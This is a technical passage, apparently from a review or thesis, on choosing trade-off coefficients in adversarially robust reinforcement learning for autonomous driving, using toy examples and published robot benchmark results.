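The worst action has weight $m=\alpha\beta$, and the policy change has weight $k=\beta(1-\alpha)$. The weights add up to $\beta$, and $\alpha$ sets how $\beta$ is split between them, so $\beta$ alone does not determine either weight. For example, the settings $\beta=1.25,\ \alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=10,\ \alpha=0.9$ both give $k=1$, but $m$ is 0.25 in the first case and 9 in the second.

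Raising $\beta$ can raise the objective without making the car drive better. When the toy car from the background section always changes left in the blocked state, that action is worth 6.16 and the worst action 5.55 (again leaving the later $\beta$ terms out of the action values). With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, both weights are 0.1. If a shift can change the car's behaviour completely, the objective is $6.16+0.1\times5.55-0.1\times1=6.62$, which is higher than the return without any adversary. This happens because rewards are positive here, so even the worst action has a positive value, and the objective adds a fraction of it.

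### Where the worst action has its effect

The policy update holds the action values fixed, so the policy gradient that He and colleagues derive contains only the average action value and $J_o$, not the worst action's value. If $k$ is close to 0, the policy update has the same form as in ordinary training, however large $m$ is.

The dynamics term acts only through the critic, by changing which states the car steers toward. Suppose the car can move into a nearly empty left lane or a faster but crowded right lane, for the same immediate reward.

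| Lane | Best action there | Worst action there | Value at $m=0$ | Value at $m=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 9 | 10 | 11.8 |
| Right | 11 | 2 | 11 | 11.4 |

The car moves right when $m=0$, but when $m=0.2$ it moves left because a mistake there does little harm. The switch happens at $m=1/7$. Once the car is in either lane, it still takes the action with the highest value. The term makes the car avoid places where a mistake would do a lot of harm, but it doesn't make an action there less attractive unless that action leads to another such place.

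This works only because the worst value differs between the lanes. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) analyses an adversary that, with a fixed probability $R$, sends the agent to the worst state in the problem. That state is the same wherever the agent is and whatever it does, so the adversary subtracts the same amount from every option. The best policy is that of an ordinary MDP with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$ instead of $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.1$, the discount factor falls to 0.891, so the agent looks about 9 steps ahead instead of 100. In the lane example, this adversary would never change the car's choice, because the immediate rewards are equal and the right lane keeps its higher value.

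### An adversary that sometimes takes over

The two return terms have a simple interpretation as a mixture:

$$\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\beta\min_aQ(s,a)=(1+\alpha\beta)\Big[(1-\rho)\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)+\rho\min_aQ(s,a)\Big],\qquad\rho=\frac{\alpha\beta}{1+\alpha\beta}.$$

The bracket is the expected value when the car follows its policy with probability $1-\rho$ and an adversary takes the worst action with probability $\rho$. At $\alpha\beta=0.25$, for example, the adversary chooses the action with probability $0.2$.

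Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, study this situation, which they call the probabilistic action-robust MDP. They relate it to abrupt disturbances, such as someone pushing a robot. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give its value equation for a task with a fixed number of steps. Each state's value is the bracket above, with no factor in front. The weights sum to one, so the value is the agent's expected return if the adversary takes over with probability $\rho$ at every step. Tessler and colleagues also show that the model is a special case of the robust MDP, so its value is a guarantee against a set of transition models and rewards.

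In the SR-MDP the weights sum to $1+\alpha\beta$. The extra factor might look harmless, since multiplying an objective by a constant doesn't change which policy is best. But it enters again at every step of the recursion. Leave out $J_o$ for the moment and write $W(s)=V(s)/(1+\alpha\beta)$. Then

$$W(s)=(1-\rho)\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)+\rho\min_aQ(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma(1+\alpha\beta)\,\mathbb{E}\big[W(s')\big].$$

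This is a probabilistic action-robust MDP with the discount factor $\gamma(1+\alpha\beta)$ instead of $\gamma$. Raising $\beta$ therefore makes the car more cautious and also gives later rewards more weight. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha\beta=0.05$, the adversary's probability is 4.8% and the effective discount factor is 0.945. A reward ten steps away counts for 57% of a reward now, instead of 35%. A designer who wants only the added caution can divide $\gamma$ by $1+\alpha\beta$ beforehand.

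Convergence requires $\gamma(1+\alpha\beta) < 1$, which keeps $\rho$ under 1% when $\gamma=0.99$. Tessler and colleagues trained policies for a simulated hopping robot with adversary probabilities from 1% to 20%, then tested them with body masses not used in training. Probabilities of 10% to 15% gave the best results. Without the correction to $\gamma$, an SR-MDP with a long horizon can't give the adversary nearly that much influence.

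The training data also differ. In the main experiments of Tessler and colleagues, the agent carries out the adversary's actions during training, whereas the SR-MDP car always acts on its own masked policy. Tessler and colleagues also tested keeping the robust updates but collecting data without the adversary. For the probabilistic model, the improvement disappeared, because it needed both the robust updates and the adversary's actions in the data. One plausible reason is that an agent that seldom makes serious mistakes has few examples of their consequences to learn from. If the same holds for driving, the dynamics term will have less effect than the formula implies, especially because the mask keeps the most dangerous actions out of the data.

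The method has a mixed record even when the data include the adversary's actions. Tessler and colleagues found that it beat ordinary training in most of their simulated robot tasks, often even without disturbances, but did worse at balancing a pendulum, where the adversary may have been too strong. Nie and colleagues later compared a newer baseline, TD3, with the better of two methods from Tessler and colleagues' paper. TD3 scored 9,745 on the HalfCheetah robot without attacks, while the robust method scored 1,461. The robust method did better on Walker2d under an attack that minimised the action value, scoring 2,389 to TD3's 1,938.

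In the method of Nie and colleagues, a worst-case term can also reach the policy's gradient, because the adversary adds a small perturbation to the action the policy chose and the worst outcome therefore depends on that choice. For example, if a small error would make the car hit a kerb, the policy can improve its worst case by steering further away. An adversary that replaces the action outright does the same damage whatever the policy chose. Replacement is easier in the SR-MDP because its five driving actions have no natural "nearby" actions, but it means that the policy update does not directly discourage risky actions.

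### Two gaps that an attacker can swap

The coefficient $k$, which penalizes policy change, directly affects the policy. In a one-step example, a car finds a large or a small gap in traffic with equal probability and drives either fast or slow.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Large gap** | 10 | 8 |
| **Small gap** | 0 | 6 |

An attacker can make either gap look like the other. To keep the algebra short, suppose the car always drives slowly when it sees a small gap, and let $p$ be the probability that it drives fast when it sees a large one. Without an attack the expected return is

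$$\tfrac12\big[10p+8(1-p)\big]+\tfrac12\cdot6=7+p.$$

Under attack, the car drives slowly at every large gap and earns 8. At a small gap, it observes a large one, so it drives fast with probability $p$ and earns $6(1-p)$ on average. The return under attack is therefore $7-3p$. Each one-point reduction in nominal return raises the return under attack by three points.

The dynamics term adds $\alpha\beta\cdot\frac12(8+0)=4\alpha\beta$ whatever $p$ is, so it has no influence on the choice. That leaves the problem of maximising $7+p-kJ_o(p)$, where

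$$J_o(p)=\tfrac12\Big[p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)-(2-p)\log_2\big(1-\tfrac p2\big)\Big].$$

The slope of $J_o$ is $\frac12\log_2\frac{2-p}{1-p}$. At the best $p$, the gain from driving fast a little more often (1 per unit of $p$) equals $k$ times this slope. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{R-2}{R-1},\qquad R=2^{2/k}.$$

At $k=2$ this reaches zero, and it stays there for larger $k$.

| $k$ | Chance of driving fast at a large gap | Policy shift $J_o$ | Nominal return | Return under attack |
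|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 7.93 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 7.67 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 7.34 | 5.97 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The return under attack rises unevenly with $k$. The first half unit adds only 0.2, while the last half unit before $k=2$ adds more than 1. Raising $k$ above 2 changes nothing, because the car already ignores its observations.

For $k$ between 0 and 2, the best policy randomises. The randomness comes entirely from the observation term, because Tessler and colleagues prove that their model has a best policy that picks one fixed action in each state.

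If the restriction to slow driving at small gaps is lifted, the car drives fast there about 1.6% of the time at $k=1.5$, although the only benefit is to make its behaviour at the two gaps more alike. The value of $k$ at which it ignores the gap completely rises from 2 to about 2.3.

The swap is an extreme attack. If the shift is limited to a small size, the attacker can make the car confuse only similar gaps, so the car can still drive fast at very large gaps and slowly at very small ones. It incurs a penalty only near the boundary between the two, and it can reduce that penalty by changing its behaviour gradually, since $J_o$ is only 0.007 when a shift moves the chance of driving fast from 0.45 to 0.55.

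### A price, not a sliding scale

It would be easy to read $\beta$ as a slider, with the nominal return at one end and the return under attack at the other. A real slider would give the return under attack a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and maximise

$$(1-w)(7+p)+w(7-3p)=7+(1-4w)\,p.$$

The best policy is then to always drive fast at a large gap if $w$ is below 1/4, and never to do so if $w$ is above 1/4. None of the mixed policies in the table is ever the only best choice. The two methods give the same results at their extremes here, but they reach them in different ways, which matters when the stakes change.

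Suppose driving fast at a small gap causes a crash worth −90 instead of 0. The return under attack becomes $7-48p$, and the slider switches to slow driving at $w=1/49$, or about 2%. The penalised problem doesn't change, because the nominal return and the policy shift are the same. At $k=1$ the car still drives fast at two thirds of large gaps, and its return under attack falls from 5 to −25. In a longer drive the dynamics term would help by lowering the value of approaching small gaps, but it would have no effect at the gap itself.

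The coefficient can also make the car too cautious. If driving fast at a small gap were worth 5.9, almost as much as driving slowly, caution would hardly help against an attack. Under attack, a car that always drives fast when it sees a large gap would earn 6.95, compared with 7 for one that never does. At $k=2$ the car would still give up one point of nominal return to gain that 0.05.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes a fixed weight on a robustness penalty as a fixed Lagrange multiplier, the same kind of multiplier that the previous section used for cost limits. The designer chooses the weight, which determines the limit on the penalized quantity. In the example, $k=1$ produces the policy with the highest nominal return among those whose policy shift is at most 0.46.

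The coefficient $k$ is in units of reward, so if every payoff in the example were ten times larger, $k$ would have to be 20 instead of 2 to stop the car from driving fast. The slider's threshold would still be a quarter.

The bound of Zhang and colleagues on the return lost to an attack does take the stakes into account, because it multiplies the policy change by the largest possible reward or penalty. In the one-step example it allows a loss of up to $20p$, where the true loss is $4p$. With the crash, these become $180p$ and $49p$. A fixed $k$ has no such adjustment. (Andam and colleagues also correct the constant in the bound, to $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.99$ it rises from 19,802 to 20,000 times $R_{\max}$, so the earlier calculations hardly change.)

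Nie and colleagues' weight $\omega$ is a share of a fixed total, so it behaves much more like a slider. In their tests on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, $\omega=0.6$, which favours the ordinary value, did better under weak attacks such as random noise, while $\omega=0.4$ did better under strong attacks.

### Using both weights together

The policy-change penalty doesn't depend on how much an attack would reduce returns, so it makes sense to add a term that depends on returns. Andam and colleagues support this by proving that the loss under attack is at most the sum of two parts, one that shrinks as the policy's worst-case action values improve and one proportional to the average policy change. Reducing only one part can leave the other large.

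The experiments compare a penalty on policy change (SA), a method that favours actions with a good worst-case value (WocaR-RL), and the two together. Each trained robot faced 2,328 separately configured attackers from three families. The table gives the return without an attack, then the lowest of the returns against the three families.

| Robot | SA | WocaR-RL | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 / 3,796 | 5,666 / −89 | 4,786 / 4,397 |
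| Hopper | 3,555 / 1,129 | 3,317 / 596 | 3,147 / 1,151 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 / 401 | 6,403 / 185 | 4,800 / 4,444 |

For all three robots, the combination had the highest return under attack and the lowest return without an attack, though its lead over SA under attack was negligible for Hopper. The Walker2d result is the most striking because each method alone failed almost completely. Andam and colleagues report the agent that did best under attack from each set of training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

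These results favour an objective with both a policy-change term and a worst-case value term, which is the general form of $J_\Delta$. They are weaker evidence for the particular value term in the SR-MDP, because WocaR-RL uses worst-case values to decide which actions the policy should take more often, whereas $J_d$ does not affect that decision. Measuring $J_d$'s contribution would require varying $m$ while holding $k$ fixed, which means changing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together, because raising $\beta$ alone changes both weights.

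## Setting the trade-off coefficient

It is easier to choose the two weights first, $k$ on policy change and $m$ on the worst action's value, and then compute $\beta=m+k$ and $\alpha=m/(m+k)$ from them.

He and colleagues report no test of different $\beta$ values and don't state which $\beta$, $\alpha$ or $\gamma$ they used. Their article refers to a supplementary table for the hyperparameters, but the published text doesn't include it. *面向可信自动驾驶决策* (He, Huang and Lv, 2023), the Chinese version of the article, omits the values too. The test results don't help to reconstruct them, because in normal traffic attacks changed the policy by an average divergence of about $4\times10^{-12}$, and the penalty would be negligible even at $k=1{,}000$. A $\beta$ ten times smaller might have worked just as well.

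### Weights and units

Because $k$ is in units of reward, multiplying all rewards by ten while keeping $\beta$ fixed makes the penalty on policy change ten times weaker relative to the return. The dynamics term keeps its relative strength because it is an action value and scales with the rewards.

Raising $\beta$ tenfold to compensate would restore $k$ but make $m$ ten times too large. When rewards grow by a factor $c$, the settings that leave the best policy unchanged are

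$$\beta'=\beta\,\big[\alpha+c(1-\alpha)\big],\qquad \alpha'=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+c(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\beta=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the weights $k$ and $m$ are both 0.1. If rewards are ten times larger, the settings become $\beta'=1.1$ and $\alpha'=0.09$, which give $k=1$ and $m=0.1$. Setting $\beta=2$ and keeping $\alpha=0.5$ would give $m=1$, far above the convergence limit at $\gamma=0.9$.

The weight $k$ is the most reward per step that the policy will give up to avoid a complete change of behaviour. In the driving task, going at 25 m/s instead of 35 m/s loses about 0.25 reward per step. So at $k=1$, the car will slow down permanently if doing so lowers $J_o$ by more than 0.25 at every step.

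The length of a step also affects how strong $k$ is. If the car decides ten times a second instead of once but earns the same reward per second, each step brings a tenth of the reward. $J_o$ can still reach 1 at every step, so the same $k$ is ten times as strong relative to the reward. Reward normalisation can also change the strength of $k$. Some training code divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, and if that estimate grows from 1 to 5 during training, a fixed $k$ becomes five times as strong.

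### The same coefficient in image classification

TRADES, a training method for image classifiers, has a coefficient of the same kind but without the problem of units. Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). An attacker may alter an image $x$ slightly, within an allowed set $B(x)$, and the classifier $f$ minimises the average of

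$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'\in B(x)}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big).$$

The first term is the loss on the correct label $y$. The second measures how much the prediction for the altered image $x'$ differs from the prediction for the original. Like $J_o$, it ignores whether the change does harm. The paper writes the coefficient $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 lowered ordinary accuracy from about 89% to 85% and raised accuracy under attack from about 49% to 57%.

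Both terms in TRADES are classification losses, so $\beta$ has no units. A change in output is also a better proxy for damage in classification than in driving. Changing a correct answer always adds exactly one error, so the error rate under attack is the ordinary error rate plus the share of images that the classifier gets right but an attacker can flip. A changed driving action may do no harm or may end the drive. A value of $\beta$ that works in TRADES, such as 6, therefore doesn't indicate which coefficient to use in the SR-MDP.

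### Searching for a fixed value

The simplest way to choose $k$ is to fix $m$, train policies with values of $k$ a factor of ten apart, attack each policy, and then search more finely around the best value. At $\gamma=0.99$ the convergence limit keeps $m$ below about 0.01, so for any sizeable $k$ this is practically a search over $\beta$.

Andam and colleagues searched in this way for their baselines. For the policy-change penalty, SA, they tried weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, with several learning rates and three random seeds. They kept the agents with good ordinary returns, discarded those that did badly against 40 attackers, and ran the full test only on the rest.

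That order probably favours small weights, because a policy that gives up some ordinary return for a large gain under attack may be eliminated at the first stage. This might explain why the SA agent reported for the Walker2d robot did so well without an attack and so badly under one.

Attacking every candidate would avoid the problem but take a lot of compute. Running the full set of attackers took 1,382 CPU-hours for one method on one robot, so testing five weights would take about 6,900 CPU-hours, not including training.

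The result of a search can also be hard to reproduce. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, tested SA on the same robots and with the same perturbation limits as Andam and colleagues. SA's worst return under attack was 1,443 on HalfCheetah and 997 on Walker2d, compared with 3,796 and 401 in Andam and colleagues' tests. Both groups tuned the weights, but Li and colleagues report the median of 17 trained agents, while Andam and colleagues report the best agent from a sweep. The attackers and training settings also differed.

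A chosen value of the trade-off coefficient $k$ is suspect if repeated runs with the same $k$ differ more than runs with different $k$. It is also suspect if it lies at the end of the search range, since the true optimum may be outside that range. Any change to the rewards, the decision interval or the perturbation limit requires a new search.

### Tracing the whole frontier

A sweep uses the same training runs but keeps all the results. The designer plots each policy's nominal return against its return under attack and removes every policy that another one beats on both. The remaining policies are Pareto-efficient, meaning that switching from one to another improves one measure only by worsening the other. The designer can then see how much nominal return they would lose for each gain in robustness before choosing.

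For small problems, this frontier can sometimes be computed exactly. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, weigh nominal performance against the worst performance over all plausible models. When only the rewards are uncertain, their method finds every Pareto-efficient policy by parametric linear programming, which tracks how the solution of a linear optimisation problem changes as one of its numbers varies.

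The toy car from the background section shows why uncertain rewards are the easy case. Suppose each left change might carry an unmeasured penalty of up to 0.3. From the blocked state, always changing left is worth 6.16 if the penalty is zero and 5.01 in the worst case, while always changing right is worth 5.63 in both cases. The zero-penalty and worst-case returns are both weighted sums of how often the car takes each action, so the problem is linear. Always changing left is best if the worst case gets less than 47% of the total weight, and always changing right is best above that. Randomising between these two policies gives the points on the straight line between them, which is the whole frontier.

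The problem is harder when the transitions are uncertain. Xu and Mannor show that the best compromise may then be non-Markovian, meaning that the policy has to remember more than the current state, and that finding it is intractable in general. In the toy car example, left changes are again estimated to succeed half the time, but they may succeed only one time in five. One policy that uses memory is to change left until the first failure and change right from then on.

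| Policy when blocked | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Always change left | 6.16 | 3.91 |
| Always change right | 5.63 | 5.63 |
| Change left with probability 0.34, otherwise right | 5.82 | 5.17 |
| Change left until the first failure, then always right | 5.82 | 5.31 |

The last two policies have the same nominal return, but the one with memory does better in the worst case. It soon abandons left changes if they are unreliable and keeps using them for a while if they work. No memoryless policy with a nominal return of 5.82 has a worst-case return above 5.17.

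The SR-MDP's policy takes only the current state as input, so a sweep over $\beta$ can't find such compromises, however fine the grid. In real driving, memory could also help against false observations, since a truck that vanishes from one reading to the next is probably still there. Adding a few past observations to the state would be an easy way to test this.

A sweep can also mislead if it stops too early. In the example with two gaps in traffic, most of the gain under attack came just before $k$ reached 2, so a designer who stopped at 0.5 would have concluded that the penalty hardly works. If a larger $k$ lowers both returns, there may be a problem with training.

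### Setting a limit and letting training find the weight

Instead of choosing a price, the designer can state how much loss or policy change is acceptable and let an algorithm adjust the weight, as Lagrangian methods do for safety costs. Andam and colleagues treat robustness this way. One of their methods, RaC-SA, maximises the ordinary return $J(\pi)$ on the condition that an attack reduces it by at most a chosen fraction $\eta$:

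$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\le\eta\,|J(\pi)|,$$

where $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the policy as it behaves under the strongest attack. The return under that attack is hard to measure during training, so the algorithm replaces the left side with $C(\pi)$, the bound with the corrected constant from the previous section. $C(\pi)$ is proportional to the largest reward and to the average policy change. After each batch of data, the algorithm adjusts the weight $\lambda$ on the penalty by

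$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ \lambda+\nu\,\big(C(\pi)-\eta\,|J(\pi)|\big)\big\},$$

with a small step size $\nu$.

This mostly solves the problem of units. If all rewards grow tenfold, both sides of the condition grow tenfold, so a tolerance of 20% keeps its meaning. The algorithm also rescales the penalty's gradient to the same length as the return's, which makes $\lambda$ a relative weight. Only the step size still depends on the reward scale.

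The table compares RaC-SA with the fixed-weight method SA. Each pair of numbers gives the return without an attack and the lowest return against three families of attackers. The tolerance is the one used for the reported RaC-SA agent.

| Robot | SA, fixed weight | RaC-SA, adjusted weight | Tolerance | Actual loss with RaC-SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 / 3,796 | 4,983 / 4,802 | 50% | 4% |
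| Hopper | 3,555 / 1,129 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 20% | 53% |
| Walker2d | 6,129 / 401 | 5,763 / 3,866 | 10% | 33% |

Adjusting the weight helped a great deal on two robots, but on Hopper it reduced the ordinary return by a third with no benefit. In the last two columns, the actual loss bears no relation to the tolerance. The loss was smallest where the tolerance was loosest, and it exceeded both of the stricter tolerances.

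The large constant in the bound, $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$ at $\gamma=0.99$, is probably one reason. Even for a policy with the largest possible return, a tolerance of 20% requires an average policy change of at most 0.001. If training can't reach that, $\lambda$ keeps rising. Andam and colleagues cap $\lambda$ at a value between 0.05 and 1, which they also choose by search, and once $\lambda$ reaches the cap, the weight is fixed again. They also leave out a term for how much the policy changes between updates. Their bound on the resulting violation is so loose that a change of 0.0025 per update could allow a loss as large as the largest possible return.

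In practice, $\eta$ also has to be tuned, though it may be easier to tune than $\beta$. Andam and colleagues tried 10%, 20% and 50% against one family of attackers and found 20% the most consistent. RaC-SA's return under attack on Walker2d was 4,564 at 20% but fell to 1,679 at 50%. A stricter tolerance isn't always safer. RaC-Radial, a related method, scored 888 on HalfCheetah at 10% and 4,680 at 20%. The adjustment added about 19 minutes to a training run of a little over two hours.

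For the SR-MDP, a simpler version would put the limit on $J_o$ directly, as the group's earlier lane-change method did with its own measure of policy change. The designer keeps $m$ fixed, chooses a limit $\varepsilon$, and updates

$$k\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ k+\nu\,(\bar J_o-\varepsilon)\big\},$$

where $\bar J_o$ is the average policy change in the latest data. A limit of 0.0001 means that the shift alters at most about 1.2% of the car's actions, by the inequality that links $J_o$ to total variation. The limit has no reward units, but it takes no account of the stakes, so that 1.2% could include the one action that causes a crash.

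The weight is worth recording throughout training. If it keeps rising or stays at its cap, the policy can't meet the limit. If it falls to zero and stays there, the limit has no effect, either because the policy is already robust or because the training adversary is too weak to reveal that it isn't.

### Putting the worst case first

A designer can also avoid the trade-off by first finding the policies with the best possible worst case, then using performance under better conditions only to choose among them, and so needs no coefficient.

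Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) develop this idea for uncertain transition probabilities in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. In their terms, one policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every plausible model and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. They look for best-effort policies that also have the highest worst-case return.

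Their example shows why the second requirement isn't enough. An agent starts in a state with no reward and can move to one with a reward of 1 per step. One action gets it there with probability $\xi$ and another with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ may be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is 0 and the agent never leaves, so every policy has a worst-case return of zero and an ordinary robust method does not favor either action. But the second action is better for every other value of $\xi$. At $\xi=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, its return is 6.2, compared with 4.5 for the first.

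Abate and colleagues prove that a policy meeting both requirements always exists if the adversary chooses the transitions out of each state separately. Their algorithm first finds all policies with the best worst case. If there are several, it keeps those that do best under the most favourable model. If a tie remains, it compares how quickly each policy's return improves as the model moves away from the worst case, and how slowly the return falls as the model moves away from the best.

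They tested the method on a slippery grid. For each direction, the agent could choose between a move with a fixed chance of slipping and a move whose chance of slipping might be lower but was never higher. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, chose the second kind in only 21% to 23% of states when the first kind came first in its list of actions. With the extra step, the agent chose the second kind in every state. On a grid of 10,000 states, the extra step raised the running time from about 49 to 54 seconds. In the group's own, slower program, comparing rates of improvement gave the same result and added less than 10% to the running time.

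A designer who has an estimated model can use it, instead of the most favourable model, to break ties among the policies with the best worst case. If only one of these policies has the highest nominal return, no other policy can dominate it. A dominating policy would also have the best worst case and at least as high a nominal return, so the first policy would not be the only one with the highest.

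The weakness of a strict order is that the estimate matters only when the worst cases are exactly equal. Suppose the toy car's left changes succeed with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, while right changes always succeed with probability 0.4. Their worst cases are equal, so the rule chooses left, which is worth 0.54 more under the estimate of 0.5. If the lower limit is 0.39 instead of 0.4, the rule chooses right and gives up that 0.54 to gain 0.06 in the worst case, which few designers would want. Abate and colleagues name policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case as a next step. Allowing a small shortfall would be the obvious remedy, but its size would be another number to choose.

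The order must also apply to the return under attack. If a designer put $J_o$ first, the best possible value would be zero, which any car that ignores its observations achieves. The second step could then choose only among policies with $J_o=0$, which are those that ignore observations and any others that stay the same under every allowed shift. Low nominal return together with a single robust optimum is the usual sign that the strict order is too restrictive.

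### Whether robustness has to cost return

All four methods assume that a trade-off exists. The three-state ring in the section on the adversary has one, because the best ordinary policy earns nothing under attack. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) and a 2025 extension, Haoran Li and colleagues argue that most practical tasks don't have this trade-off.

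Their argument depends on restricting the adversary, which in each state $s$ may use only a set $B^*(s)$ of false observations that do not change the best action. The best ordinary policy then takes the same action whether it receives the true state or a false one, so attacks do not harm it. No other policy can do better under attack, because the adversary can always leave the observation unchanged, and no policy beats the ordinary optimum when there is no attack. So a single policy is optimal with and without an adversary, from every starting state.

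The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Whether the assumption applies to a real task depends on how often a realistic sensor error changes the best action. With discrete actions, as in the driving task, this happens only near the boundaries where the best action switches. With continuous actions, the best action usually changes a little whenever the state does, so the assumption can hold strictly only in special cases, although the losses from violating it may be small.

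If the condition holds, $k$ does not affect which policy is best, because the ordinary optimum has $J_o=0$ and so incurs no penalty at any $k$. (The weight $m$ can still change the best policy, since it concerns bad actions, not false observations.) A larger $\beta$ would then not reduce nominal return in principle, so any drop a designer saw would have to come from the training.

Li and colleagues blame this. They trained simulated robots in the ordinary way and against the strongest adversary they could find, then tested them with six kinds of attack. They propose BARPO as a remedy. The table shows the return without an attack and the lowest return under the six attacks.

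| Robot | Ordinary training | Strongest adversary | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary reduced the ordinary return by between 32% and 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this to policy-gradient methods, which change the policy in small steps that each improve the objective, and stop when no small step helps. A strong adversary sharply lowers the value of every vulnerable policy. If all the paths from a mediocre robust policy to a good one pass through vulnerable policies, training stops at the mediocre one. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, the best policy was the same with and without attacks, but about a third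 of the starting points led to a poor policy for this reason.

BARPO weakens the adversary by having it choose the false observation that changes the policy most, rather than the one that lowers the return most. The SR-MDP's adversary does much the same for $J_o$, but the car in an SR-MDP is penalised for that change, whereas BARPO maximises the return under the false observations. By itself, weakening the adversary raised the return without an attack by 75% to 156% compared with using the strongest adversary, and the worst return under attack by 4% to 209%.

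The version of BARPO in the table also mixes in some ordinary training, which has its own weight. When training against the strongest adversary used the same mixture, its worst return under attack was less than half of BARPO's on HalfCheetah and Ant. The milder adversary therefore accounts for much of the improvement.

These results show that much of the apparent loss in ordinary return from robustness came from the training method. On Hopper and Walker2d, BARPO beat ordinary training even without an attack. But on HalfCheetah and Ant it still had a lower return than ordinary training when there was no attack, and its worst losses under attack ranged from 34% to 64%. If the condition in the theory held for these robots, the best policy would lose nothing. Either the attacks can change the best action or the training is still far from the optimum, and the experiments can't separate the two.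 On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, mixing in ordinary training raised the ordinary return but lowered the worst-case return, so the amount of ordinary training became a new trade-off coefficient.

A designer setting $\beta$ should check whether the training caused a loss of nominal return before accepting that loss as necessary for robustness. One option is to start from a policy that already drives well and raise $k$ or the perturbation limit $\eta_1$ slowly. Andam and colleagues did something similar for their fixed-weight baselines, which reached the full perturbation limit only after three quarters of the training. If the nominal return recovers and the return under attack does not fall, the earlier loss was a training problem.

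The other check is to take states from test drives and count how often a shift within the limit changes the best action according to the critic. If this is rare, a large $k$ should reduce performance only slightly. However, the average can hide important cases. For example, if braking becomes the best action when the gap ahead falls below 90 metres, and the sensor may be off by up to 10 metres, then no policy can be sure of choosing correctly from a single reading when the gap is between 80 and 100 metres. In that range, the designer has to decide how much speed to give up for safety.

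## Solving the max-min problem: evaluation, improvement and convergence

Once a designer has chosen $\alpha$ and $\beta$, He and colleagues propose finding the policy with safe robust policy iteration, which alternates between two steps. The evaluation step computes the current policy's action values, including the adversarial terms. The improvement step finds the adversary's best reply to the policy, then changes the policy to do better against that reply. Evaluation converges only if $\alpha\beta$ is small, and the theorems cited for improvement apply to a different kind of game, although He and colleagues state that both steps converge.

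### One round of training

With a handful of states, both steps could use a table of values. The driving state consists of 15 numbers, most of them continuous, so He and colleagues train neural networks instead: an actor that gives the policy, an adversary, and two critics that estimate action values. Each critic has a target copy that follows it slowly.

The car drives with the masked policy $\pi_s$. After each step, the algorithm stores the state, the action, the reward, the next state and a collision flag in a replay buffer, which is a memory of past driving. It then draws random batches from the buffer and updates the networks in this order:

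1. The actor maximises $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,Q_{\min}(s,a)+\beta J_\Delta\big]$, where $Q_{\min}$ is the lower of the two critics' estimates. The first term moves probability towards actions with high values. The second makes the action probabilities at the true and shifted states more alike.
2. Each critic minimises the squared error $\mathbb{E}\big[(y-Q(s,a))^2\big]$, where the target is

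$$y=r+\gamma\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,\hat Q_{\min}(s',a')+\beta J_\Delta(s')\Big]$$

and $\hat Q_{\min}$ is the lower estimate of the two target copies.

3. Each target copy moves a small part of the way towards its critic. Without the copies, every update to a critic would also move the target it was trying to reach.
4. Every few rounds, the adversary minimises $J_\Delta=(\alpha-1)J_o+\alpha J_d$. This loss does not contain $\beta$, so $\beta$ affects the adversary only through the policy and the critics.

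For example, let $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.5$. The car receives a reward of 0.9 and reaches a state where its policy's average action value is 50.6, the worst action has a value of 45 and $J_o$ is 0.1. Then $J_\Delta=-0.099+0.45=0.351$, and the target is $0.9+0.99\times(50.6+0.176)=51.17$. Without an adversary, the target would be 50.99. The observation term lowers it by 0.05 and the dynamics term raises it by 0.22.

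### When evaluation converges

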